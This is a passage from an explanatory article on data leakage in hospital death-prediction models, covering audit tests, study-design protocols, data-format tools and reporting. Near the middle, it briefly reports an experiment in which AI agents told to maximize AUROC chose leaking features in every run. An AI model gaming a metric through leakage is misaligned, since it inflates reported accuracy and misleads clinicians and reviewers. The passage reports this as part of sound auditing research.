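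The importance scores can also be wrong. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) tested two common explanation methods on a model simple enough to calculate the true importance of every feature. KernelSHAP put about 94% of pairs of features in the right order when it had 500 samples. LIME got about 81% right however many samples it had, and its top ten features included only about six of the true top ten. The model had fewer than 40 features, whereas a model that uses whole health records has many thousands.

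*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested three types of explanation on models trained to rely on misleading signals, such as a blurred background. The explanations were ineffective at revealing a signal that the user did not already suspect. Attribution sometimes also pointed to signals that the model did not use.

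Attribution is still useful for finding possible leaks, particularly in notes. *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026) points out that researchers usually filter notes by time and delete explicit terms, but that this doesn't reliably remove indirect hints, such as discharge plans in an ordinary progress note. It proposes using attribution to look for such hints both before and after training the final model. Researchers predicting death could search for phrases about family meetings in the same way.

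### Retraining without groups of features

A researcher can measure how much a group of features contributes by removing the whole group, retraining the model and testing it on the same patients. Retraining is necessary because the original model's weights still depend on the removed features. The researcher can do this in tiers, starting with the most suspicious group and continuing to less suspicious ones.

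Bin Tareaf and colleagues did this with ten models that identify people who have had a heart attack. The models do not predict death. The data came from a US telephone survey of 442,067 people in 2022, and the outcome was whether a person reported ever having had a heart attack. Published models based on such surveys tend to have an AUROC near 0.89. The researchers chose the tiers before they trained anything:

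| Features in the model | Number | AUROC of the ten models | AUPRC of the ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 39 | 0.8905–0.8933 | 0.412–0.429 |
| Without diagnosed angina or heart disease, and without chest scans | 37 | 0.8395–0.8440 | 0.255–0.266 |
| Also without a past stroke | 36 | 0.8309–0.8362 | 0.233–0.243 |
| Only what people can report without having seen a doctor | 15 | 0.8178–0.8225 | 0.210–0.219 |

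The ten models ranged from logistic regression to large pretrained networks for tabular data. Removing the two features in the second row lowered every model's AUROC by about 0.05. The simple models had also reached 0.89 and lost the same amount, so the excess came from the data rather than from a clever method.

However, the test can't show that this excess was leakage. Calling it leakage depends on the judgment that people typically get the angina diagnosis and the scan after the heart attack or because of it. But angina is also a warning sign of a heart attack, and a survey at a single point in time doesn't show which came first. In a real forecast, some of the 0.05 might be legitimate.

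For a model that predicts death in the hospital, the first tier to remove could be discharge codes and total length of stay. The next tiers could be palliative consultations and orders that limit treatment, then notes, and then all other orders and drugs, leaving only measurements of the patient's body.

Removing a group of features can understate its effect if other features replace it. In the earlier example, 65% of patients with a comfort care order had at least two of three traces of it, compared with 0.7% of other patients. With the Stanford figures and an AUROC of 0.85 for all other features, the model has an AUROC of 0.92 with the order, 0.89 without the order but with its traces, and 0.85 without either. Removing only the order would lower the AUROC by 0.03, although the decision behind the order contributes 0.07.

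The AUROC alone can also make a leak look small. *LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) predicted in-hospital death as of 24 hours after admission, using 430,731 MIMIC-IV admissions. Including late laboratory results, procedures and length of stay raised the AUROC by only 0.07 but the AUPRC by 0.38. An AUROC that is already high has little room to rise, so a tier test should report both measures.

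A tier can also be a single feature. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* replaces earlier results for an intensive care model whose input included total length of stay. Without this leak, the AUROC fell from 0.853 to 0.834, and from 0.840 to 0.820 in a simpler variant. The researchers changed the scaling of age and sex at the same time, so 0.02 is only a rough estimate of the leak's effect. An AUROC of 0.853 would not have looked suspicious, and the single-feature scan would probably have missed the leak because length of stay predicts death poorly by itself. The researchers found it by checking what each part of the input contained.

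Researchers can also do the reverse and keep only the suspicious features. *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs* (Hendel, 2026) trained a model to predict sepsis 12 hours ahead using only the hour of the stay and how often staff had taken each kind of measurement. Its AUROC on new patients was 0.761, and adding the measured values raised it by only 0.018. This shows that a model can score nearly as well without any measured values, but it is not evidence of a leak, because the counts are available at the prediction time. The charges model does something similar for death.

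### AUROC by lead time

For this test, the model makes predictions at times counted from admission, such as every morning. The researcher groups the predictions for patients who died by hours left until death, then calculates an AUROC for each group by comparing it with predictions for survivors at the same point in their stays.

If the model relies on end-of-life orders, its curve should rise steeply in the last day. But such a rise can also occur without them. The network of Pardo and colleagues improved sharply toward the end of the stay with hardly any such orders in its input. To check whether orders or notes contribute to the rise, the researcher can draw a second curve for a model retrained without them. If the curves coincide two days before death and separate in the last twelve hours, orders or notes are a likely reason. DNR decisions in intensive care in Boston typically came that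 close to death.

A very high and flat curve is also suspicious, because a death should be harder to predict the further away it is. The model may be using data that is equally informative throughout the stay, such as the final diagnosis codes.

The main practical problem is that each group contains only some of the deaths. In outpatient records that Sainsbury and colleagues used, the test data for a 48-hour window contained only about three deaths, too few for a meaningful AUROC. Useful lead times also differ by setting, from hours or days in intensive care to months or years for outpatients.

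### The deletion test

The deletion test checks the program that prepares the data, so it needs neither a trained model nor any outcomes. The researcher builds each patient's features twice. The first time, the program runs on the full record with its usual cut-off at the prediction time. The second time, the researcher first deletes every row that became available after that time and then runs the same program. If $R$ is the full record, $R_{\le T}$ the rows available by the prediction time $T$, and $\phi$ the program, the results must be identical:

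$$\phi(R, T) = \phi(R_{\le T}, T)$$

Any difference means that a later row affected a feature, and it also shows which feature.

Suppose one feature for the woman with pneumonia is her lowest oxygen level so far. At hour 44 it was 86%, but shortly before her death it fell to 70%. A program that calculates the minimum for the whole stay and then removes everything after hour 44 will give the model 70%. If the later records are deleted before the program runs, it will give 86%. *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?* (2026), which predicts students' results from their activity in online courses, states that records should be cut by time before they are summarized or joined, which prevents this error.

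*OncoTraj* (Sarkar and Thakur, 2026) shows how large such an error can be. The benchmark covers 813 lung cancer patients who took the drug osimertinib, and it concerns cancer progression, not death. An early version was meant to use only records up to the start of treatment to predict whether the cancer would ever progress. Its AUROC was 0.92 to 0.94, which Sarkar and Thakur found suspiciously high. Two features, the latest level of a tumor mutation and its rate of change, included samples taken after treatment began, some of them close to the progression. After Sarkar and Thakur rebuilt the program and added the deletion test as an automatic check, the AUROC fell to chance.

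The choice of outcome partly explains the size of that fall. The cancer eventually progresses in nearly all of these patients, so a model without leakage had almost nothing to predict. When Sarkar and Thakur changed the outcome to progression within 12 months, the AUROC was 0.680. Within the largest of their three data sources, it was 0.596, with a confidence interval that included 0.5, the value expected by chance.

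The same data had a problem that the deletion test can't find. For 107 patients, the source gave no individual dates of progression, so the researchers assigned them all the same date, about 19 months after treatment started. All 107 therefore counted as free of progression at 12 months, and a model could predict this from the name of the data source. Removing the name lowered the AUROC from 0.716 to 0.680. The deletion test would have missed this because it deletes only later rows, and the name of the source is there from the start.

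A variant of the test changes the later rows instead of removing them. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) uses it on stock market signals, along with a second check that cuts the data at several points to find signals that depend on the data's length. For example, in the programming language Python, a negative position counts from the end of a list. If a program looks up the reading six places back for a patient who has had only three so far, it may fetch one from the end of the stay.

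The test works only if the times in the source data are correct. *Explainable Graph Neural Networks for Interbank Contagion Surveillance* (2026) used it on banking data and could detect counts that an earlier version had calculated over the full dataset, but notes that the test can't exclude leakage in the source data. In hospital data, the deletion would miss a discharge diagnosis wrongly dated to admission. It would also leave in a drug order from hour 40 whose row contains the date when staff later stopped the drug. Some databases rarely record when information became available. In a University of Colorado dataset of patients who had scans, Yang and colleagues had to assume the availability time for 99.8% of timed events.

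### Checks against the source data

Errors can enter before anyone builds a feature, so an audit should also compare the converted data with the original files. Yang and colleagues tested their *EHR2Trace* system by deliberately introducing 28 errors, and its 55 checks found all of them. Of these checks, 21 compare the output with separate evidence, for example to see whether every patient with a recorded death still has one after conversion. The other 34 checks alone found only 13 of the errors.

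The Data Quality Dashboard, a standard tool for checking hospital data, found five of the nine errors that reached the database it examines, so a table can pass ordinary quality checks and still be wrong. The full set of checks found every error, but that result is less informative because the same team designed the checks and chose the errors. Errors collected by others might be harder to find. Some of the errors did not involve timing.

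Bao and colleagues apply the same idea to individual features. Their program traces each feature to the columns it came from and accepts it only if all of those columns were available at the prediction time. It also rejects any feature whose source is missing. To test whether detection depends on column names, they renamed the leaking columns in an artificial dataset, so that length of stay became "severity index". A filter that looks for suspicious names found the leak in all ten runs before the renaming and in none afterward. Tracing found the leak every time, but it fails if someone declares a false source.

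Checks of this kind matter more now that AI agents build prediction models. Bao and colleagues told agents based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and on DeepSeek Flash to maximize the AUROC, without stating a prediction time. Both agents chose leaking features in all ten runs. When the instructions said to predict at admission, neither agent chose leaking features in any run.

### One trained model under different timing rules

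The last test keeps the trained model fixed and changes only the records it receives. The researcher prepares the test patients' records twice, once by the study's own rule and once with only the information staff could read at the prediction time, then compares the model's AUROC on the two versions. In the backdating experiment, the AUROC fell from 0.965 to 0.642. The researcher does not have to guess which feature causes the leakage, so the test suits models with thousands of inputs.

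A fall in AUROC may not be entirely due to lost information, because a model also does worse when its inputs differ from those in training. The researcher should therefore also train a new model on the available records to find out what AUROC those records can support.

Like the deletion test, this test can't detect leakage where availability times are missing or false. It also can't detect dependence on a DNR order that staff wrote before the prediction, because the order is present under both rules.

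### An audit in order

A reviewer usually has the published paper, sometimes the code, and rarely the patient records. The following order starts with what the paper alone allows:

1. Find the prediction time and how the study chose it. If it counted back from death or discharge, the AUROC doesn't describe use on a ward, whatever the other tests show.
2. Go through the inputs and ask when staff could first have read each one. Trace calculated scores to their source columns, and look for total length of stay, discharge codes and fields with no time.
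3. Check that no patient is in both the training and test data. In Hendel's sepsis data, filling gaps with a patient's last measurement seemed to raise the AUROC by 0.163 when the same patients were in both, but only by 0.046 when they were not.
4. Compare the AUROC with simpler models on the same patients and with the model's own results at earlier prediction times. A large lead over them is a reason to look further, but does not prove a leak.
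5. If the code is public and uses MIMIC-IV, run the deletion test on the open demonstration version, which has 100 patients. That is far too few to measure an AUROC, but one feature that changes after deletion is enough to prove an error.
6. Ask the researchers for the AUROC of each feature alone, the results of retraining in tiers, and the AUROC by lead time. These are summary figures, so the researchers can usually share them even if the patient records are confidential.
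7. Ask for the trained model's AUROC on records limited to what was available at the prediction time, and separately for predictions made before any order that limits treatment. The researchers have to calculate both, because they require the model and the full records.

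## How can a study be designed to prevent it?

Researchers can prevent most leakage by settling a few questions in writing before they extract any data. The protocol below does this for one task, predicting death in the hospital from the record as it stood 24 hours after admission. Most of its steps reduce either the model's accuracy or the range of patients to whom the result applies.

### The decision and the prediction time

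The protocol starts with the decision the prediction should inform, because the later choices depend on it. Suppose a senior doctor has time to visit 20 patients in person on their second day in hospital, and the hospital wants to choose patients who might die without a change of treatment. A model for comparing hospitals' death rates would need different choices at several steps.

The prediction time for every patient is 24 hours after the order to admit. It depends only on the time of admission, so the outcome can't influence it. The study includes every adult still in the hospital then. Leaving out patients who died or went home before hour 24 is fair, because staff at that hour know they are gone.

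Albu and colleagues give the general rule that a study should select its patients using only data available at the first prediction. A study of heart patients breaks this rule if it selects them by discharge codes, or by a stay on the cardiology ward that some of them only reached on day four. It could instead select them by the reason for admission, or start its predictions when each patient arrives on the ward.

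A less visible mistake is to require a minimum length of stay that extends past the prediction time. Xu, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) describe *ACES*, a program that selects patients and prediction times using a short task file. Their sample file for in-hospital death gives the model data from the first 24 hours of the stay but excludes everyone who dies or leaves before hour 48. The study therefore omits a patient who dies at hour 30, although nobody could have known at hour 24 to exclude her. Lowering the minimum stay to 24 hours would fix this.

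### What the model may read

Every timed record must pass the two-time rule from the first section, here with a limit of hour 24. For the outcome, Albu and colleagues recommend using the time of the event itself. If a patient dies at 23:50 and a clerk enters the death at 00:30, the study should use 23:50.

Some recorded times are misleading. In an example from Albu and colleagues, a nurse completes a task at 9:12 and records it at 11:31, but the software files it under 8:00, the planned time. A large share of entries at exact hours is a sign of this. If the database doesn't also store the time of saving, Albu and colleagues suggest dating such entries to the end of the nurse's shift.

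Other records have a date but no time. Suppose a model makes a prediction for a patient at 3 p.m. on Tuesday, and the pharmacy table lists a drug order for Tuesday. The cautious choice is to treat the order as if it were written at the end of the day, which keeps it out of the input even if the doctor wrote it at 9 a.m. Albu and colleagues also mention the looser choice of using noon, because doctors write most drug orders in the morning. That would include the 9 a.m. order, but it would also include an order written at 6 p.m., three hours after the prediction.

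A study can exclude any field without a timestamp unless it is on an approved list. The list can include date of birth and sex, which staff know on arrival, but not total length of stay or discharge destination, which are known only at discharge. A list of forbidden fields would be riskier, because any field the researchers forgot would go into the model. Leaving a field off an approved list by mistake would at worst make the model slightly less accurate.

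The protocol allows diagnosis codes only from earlier stays, and even those need a waiting period. The codes for the woman with pneumonia were filed a week after her stay ended. If a patient returns three days after discharge, the codes from the previous stay may not have been filed yet. If the database doesn't record filing dates, the protocol accepts codes only from stays that ended at least 30 days before the prediction.

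This rule leaves a first-time patient with no diagnoses. Albu and colleagues point out that it can also make patients look healthier than they are, because an extract that begins in 2014 leaves out any stays before that year. Researchers can avoid this by starting the study two years into the data and looking back two years for every patient.

In *Training and Scaling Compute-Optimal Physiological Waveform Foundation Models*, Li, Peng and colleagues (October 2026) use one hour of bedside recordings, such as heart and blood pressure traces, to predict death and seven other outcomes. They exclude from the input any treatment given after the prediction, final diagnoses, discharge destination, actual length of stay and the outcome labels. Such a list is easy to follow with waveforms alone but much harder with a whole health record. It also covers only information from after the prediction. All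 monitored patients are eligible for the death task, so the criteria do not exclude patients already receiving comfort care.

### The gap

A gap ensures that a correct prediction leaves time to act, so its length should come from the decision. If a doctor's visit and a new treatment need about six hours to have any effect, the gap should be six hours. Li and colleagues use the same length. For a prediction at time $T$, they count deaths in the window

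$$[\,T + 6\text{ h},\; T + 30\text{ h})$$

and drop every example in which the patient dies during the first six hours. The protocol here has no upper limit except discharge, so it counts deaths from hour 30 onward.

Leaving a gap between the time of prediction and the period in which deaths are counted excludes the most urgent deaths. Suppose 10,000 patients reach hour 24 and 200 of them later die in the hospital, 15 of them before hour 30. If the gap ends at hour 30, the study describes only the other 185 deaths. A ward can't exclude the 15 patients, because nobody knows at hour 24 who they are, and strictly speaking, excluding them breaks the rule against choosing patients by later events. If the model flags 12 of them, they still take up a doctor's visits, but a study that excludes all 15 never counts the other three as misses. The protocol therefore keeps all 15 when it counts flagged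 patients and reports them on a separate line.

A short gap also does little about end-of-life orders. With a six-hour gap, the model can still use an order that a doctor signed more than six hours before the patient died. In intensive care in Boston, the median time from DNR decision to death was 8 hours or more, so over half of those orders could still be in the input. On ordinary wards the median was seven days. A gap of a week would remove many of the ward orders, but it would also exclude the death of the woman with pneumonia, who dies 106 hours after her prediction.

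### Patients already in comfort care

The doctor's visits are meant to prevent deaths, so the protocol excludes patients with a comfort care order only if staff could read the order by hour 24. The woman with pneumonia stays in the study because her order comes at hour 122. Excluding her for that later order would remove from the study a death that a warning on day two might have prevented.

Patients with a DNR order stay in the study because many of them want every other treatment. At the Miami Beach hospital, 64% of them left the hospital alive. The study reports their results separately. The model does not use DNR orders or palliative consultations as inputs, since they would mostly lead it to flag patients whose prognosis staff have already discussed. Excluding them reduces leakage but does not eliminate it, because the drugs and tests will still contain traces of those decisions, as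 earlier sections showed.

Excluding comfort care patients changes the study population and therefore the AUROC. In the Ghent study, removing patients with DNR and palliative care codes lowered the AUROC from 0.948 to 0.879. Excluding only comfort care patients should have a smaller effect. To compare the result with other studies, readers need the number of patients and deaths removed, and the AUROC with and without those patients.

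Albu and colleagues instead suggest counting contact with palliative care, transfer to palliative care or death as the outcome. If the model ranks a patient high and the doctor then calls the palliative team, that patient no longer counts as a false alarm. But the model now predicts a mixture of deaths and referrals. In the Ghent data, 919 patients died, and 234 others had a palliative care code on admission but survived the stay. If both groups counted as positive cases, one in five would be a survivor.

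The mixture also depends on local habits, since a hospital that refers patients more readily will have more positive cases among equally ill patients. The study has to exclude anyone who has had contact with palliative care by hour 24, because otherwise the model's input could contain the outcome. This outcome would suit a hospital planning its palliative care staff, but for the doctor's visits it would produce a list made up partly of patients whom colleagues tend to refer.

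### A remedy that counted deaths as survivals

Changing the outcome to remove a leak can do more harm than the leak itself. In *Predicting the Mortality and Readmission of In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest Patients*, Chi, Ao and colleagues (2021) used insurance claims from Taiwan for 168,693 patients who had had at least one cardiac arrest in the hospital. For each visit, their model predicted whether the patient would die within the next 30 days. They noticed that the record of a visit in which the patient died usually revealed the death, for example through a diagnosis of respiratory failure. They write once that they excluded these records, and twice that they put them in the negative class, together with the patients who survived.

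Excluding patients who died in the hospital would have been reasonable, because the researchers wanted to identify high-risk survivors before discharge, when staff know who is alive. Counting those deaths as negative is a mistake. Suppose that of 1,000 visits with respiratory failure, 600 end in death, 80 are followed by death within 30 days, and 320 are followed by survival. Among patients who leave alive, the risk is 80/400, or 20%. If the 600 deaths count as negative, the risk appears to be 80/1,000, or 8%, and the model greatly underestimates the danger of respiratory failure.

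The leak also remains, with its direction reversed. Signs of death in the record now identify a negative case, so the model can raise its AUROC by giving dying patients low scores. The data contain 173,345 records of a cardiac arrest, and 82,225 patients died during their first hospitalization for one. If Chi and colleagues relabeled those deaths, they make up about 47% of the negative arrest records. The best version of the model had an AUROC of 0.808 for death after an arrest. In the extreme case where it ranked all the relabeled deaths at the bottom, an AUROC of 0.635 among the other patients would be enough to produce that figure:

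$$0.474 + 0.526 \times 0.635 = 0.808$$

The published results can't show how close the model came to this extreme. The researchers could have avoided the question by making predictions only for patients discharged alive.

### The silent run

The researchers run the deletion test on the program that prepares the data before training the model. Once the model is finished, the hospital starts the silent run. The hospital should store the inputs as well as the scores so the researchers can compare them with a later extraction of the same records, as the Michigan team did.

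The number of deaths should determine how long the run lasts. Duke's two-month run included 84 deaths, and the confidence interval for the model's AUROC was 0.83 to 0.90. The interval's width is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of deaths, so halving it would take about 336 deaths, or eight months at the same hospital. That is a long time to withhold a model that might help, but the hospital would also learn during those months whether the comfort care exclusion works with live orders and how many of the 20 daily visits would go to patients whom doctors are already worried about.

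### What shared tools contribute

Researchers can build on the Medical Event Data Standard (MEDS), a common format for hospital records in which each row holds a patient, a time, a code and sometimes a number. According to Columbia DBMI's *Columbia-Led Team Develops Open-Source Framework*, 21 institutions in 12 countries have adopted it. A separate file lists the prediction time for each case, and the model may use everything up to that time but nothing later.

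ACES works on records in this format. Its task files separate the local codes for events such as admission and death from the rules about time, so a second hospital can apply the same rules to its private data. Without such a file, a study's patient group can be hard to reconstruct. Xu and colleagues cite work that tried to do so for published MIMIC-III studies and failed more than half the time, mainly because the papers left out details. A task file also makes mistakes easier to find, as the 48-hour limit in the sample file shows.

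*A clinically meaningful foundation model evaluation for structured electronic health records* (Jeanselme, Jing and colleagues, 2025) adds a shared set of 14 prediction tasks, known as FoMoH, and compares six models on records from Columbia University's hospital and MIMIC-IV. For in-hospital death, the study includes only stays longer than 48 hours and predicts at hour 48. Because the minimum stay ends when the prediction is made, selecting the stays uses no later information. The study also requires two years of earlier records, which excludes new patients.

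A shared definition can also spread a flaw. In another of the 14 tasks, predicting schizophrenia, the prediction time is 90 days before the diagnosis or, for patients without one, 90 days before their records end. Jeanselme and colleagues chose this timing to avoid leakage, but no clinic could use it because it depends on events that haven't happened yet.

The main weakness of these tools is that the MEDS format requires only one time per record, which its documentation defines as the time when the measurement occurred. The result of a blood sample drawn at hour 40 and reported at hour 48 therefore passes the filter for a prediction at hour 44. The experiment by Yang and colleagues described earlier suggests that the harm may be small for laboratory results. Rows without a time are a bigger danger, because the format treats them as valid throughout the patient's record. If someone converts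 a table of discharge diagnoses and leaves the time empty, the model can use the diagnoses from the first hour.

The official MEDS tutorial makes such choices when it converts part of MIMIC-IV. The table of bedside charting has both an event time and a storage time, and the tutorial keeps only the event time. To avoid leakage, it leaves out length of stay and moves procedure codes that have only a date to the last second of that day. But hospitals may file procedure codes for billing after discharge, as Albu and colleagues note, so the assigned time can still be several days too early. OHDSI (2026) lists ready-made converters for several common data formats and databases, including MIMIC-IV and eICU. These save a lot of work, but every study that uses a converter also adopts its handling of time.

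The format allows extra columns, so a hospital that knows its storage times can add them. ACES can then select the patients and prediction times as usual, and a further filter can remove records that staff could not yet read at the prediction time. If the source never stored availability times, the researchers have to assume a delay, for example 12 hours for laboratory results, the upper end of the normal range given for MIMIC-III. Repeating the analysis with delays of 0 and 24 hours shows how much the AUROC depends on that assumption.

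### Reporting when each input was available

Readers can judge these choices only if the paper reports them. TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 reporting guideline, recommends stating how and when each predictor was measured. "Blood drawn at hour 40" would satisfy this, even if the result was not available until hour 48. PROBAST+AI, a 2025 tool for judging risk of bias, addresses availability more directly, because reviewers using it consider whether every predictor would be available when the model is meant to be used.

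Researchers can fill in Kapoor and Narayanan's model info sheets to argue that their model has no leakage, which includes explaining why its features are legitimate for the task. Justifying each feature is practical for a model with 30 inputs, but hardly for one that uses the thousands of codes in a whole record. Readers also can't verify the answers without the data and code.

In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan and colleagues propose a shorter alternative, a variable availability statement. It names the source of each class of variables and the assumptions about its timing, and explains how these fit the intended use. Working by class makes it feasible for large models. For the protocol in this section, it could begin: "The model runs 24 hours after admission and predicts death in the hospital from hour 30 onward, to help a senior doctor choose whom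 to visit." The rest fits in a table:

| Records | Source | Time used | Rule or assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, sex | Registration | None | Known on arrival |
| Vital signs | Nursing charts | Measurement and saving | Both by hour 24 |
| Laboratory results | Laboratory system | Sample and release of result | Both by hour 24 |
| Drug orders | Pharmacy | Date only | Dated to the end of the day |
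| Diagnosis codes | Billing, earlier stays only | Discharge from that stay | Filed within 30 days of discharge, and not edited later |
| Comfort care and DNR orders | Order system | Signing | Used to exclude or group patients, never as inputs |
| Notes, palliative consultations, length of stay, discharge destination | Various | None | Left out |

The 30 days in the fifth row of the table is a guess until someone asks the billing office, and listing it there lets readers see that assumption. Leaving out the notes probably makes the model somewhat less accurate, but including them could give it information about a family meeting before any order is entered.

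The evidence on whether written guidance of this kind reduces leakage is indirect. In the count by Ramadan and colleagues, 37 of the 92 studies used same-stay diagnosis codes despite MIMIC's documentation, so making the information available is not enough. But reading documentation is different from having to fill in a form, and the count has no comparison group of researchers who used such a form. A more useful test would compare papers from the same journal before and after it began to require such a statement.

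Stating the prediction time may help prevent leakage, at least when AI agents build the models. In an experiment by Bao and colleagues, it was enough to stop the agents from choosing leaking features.
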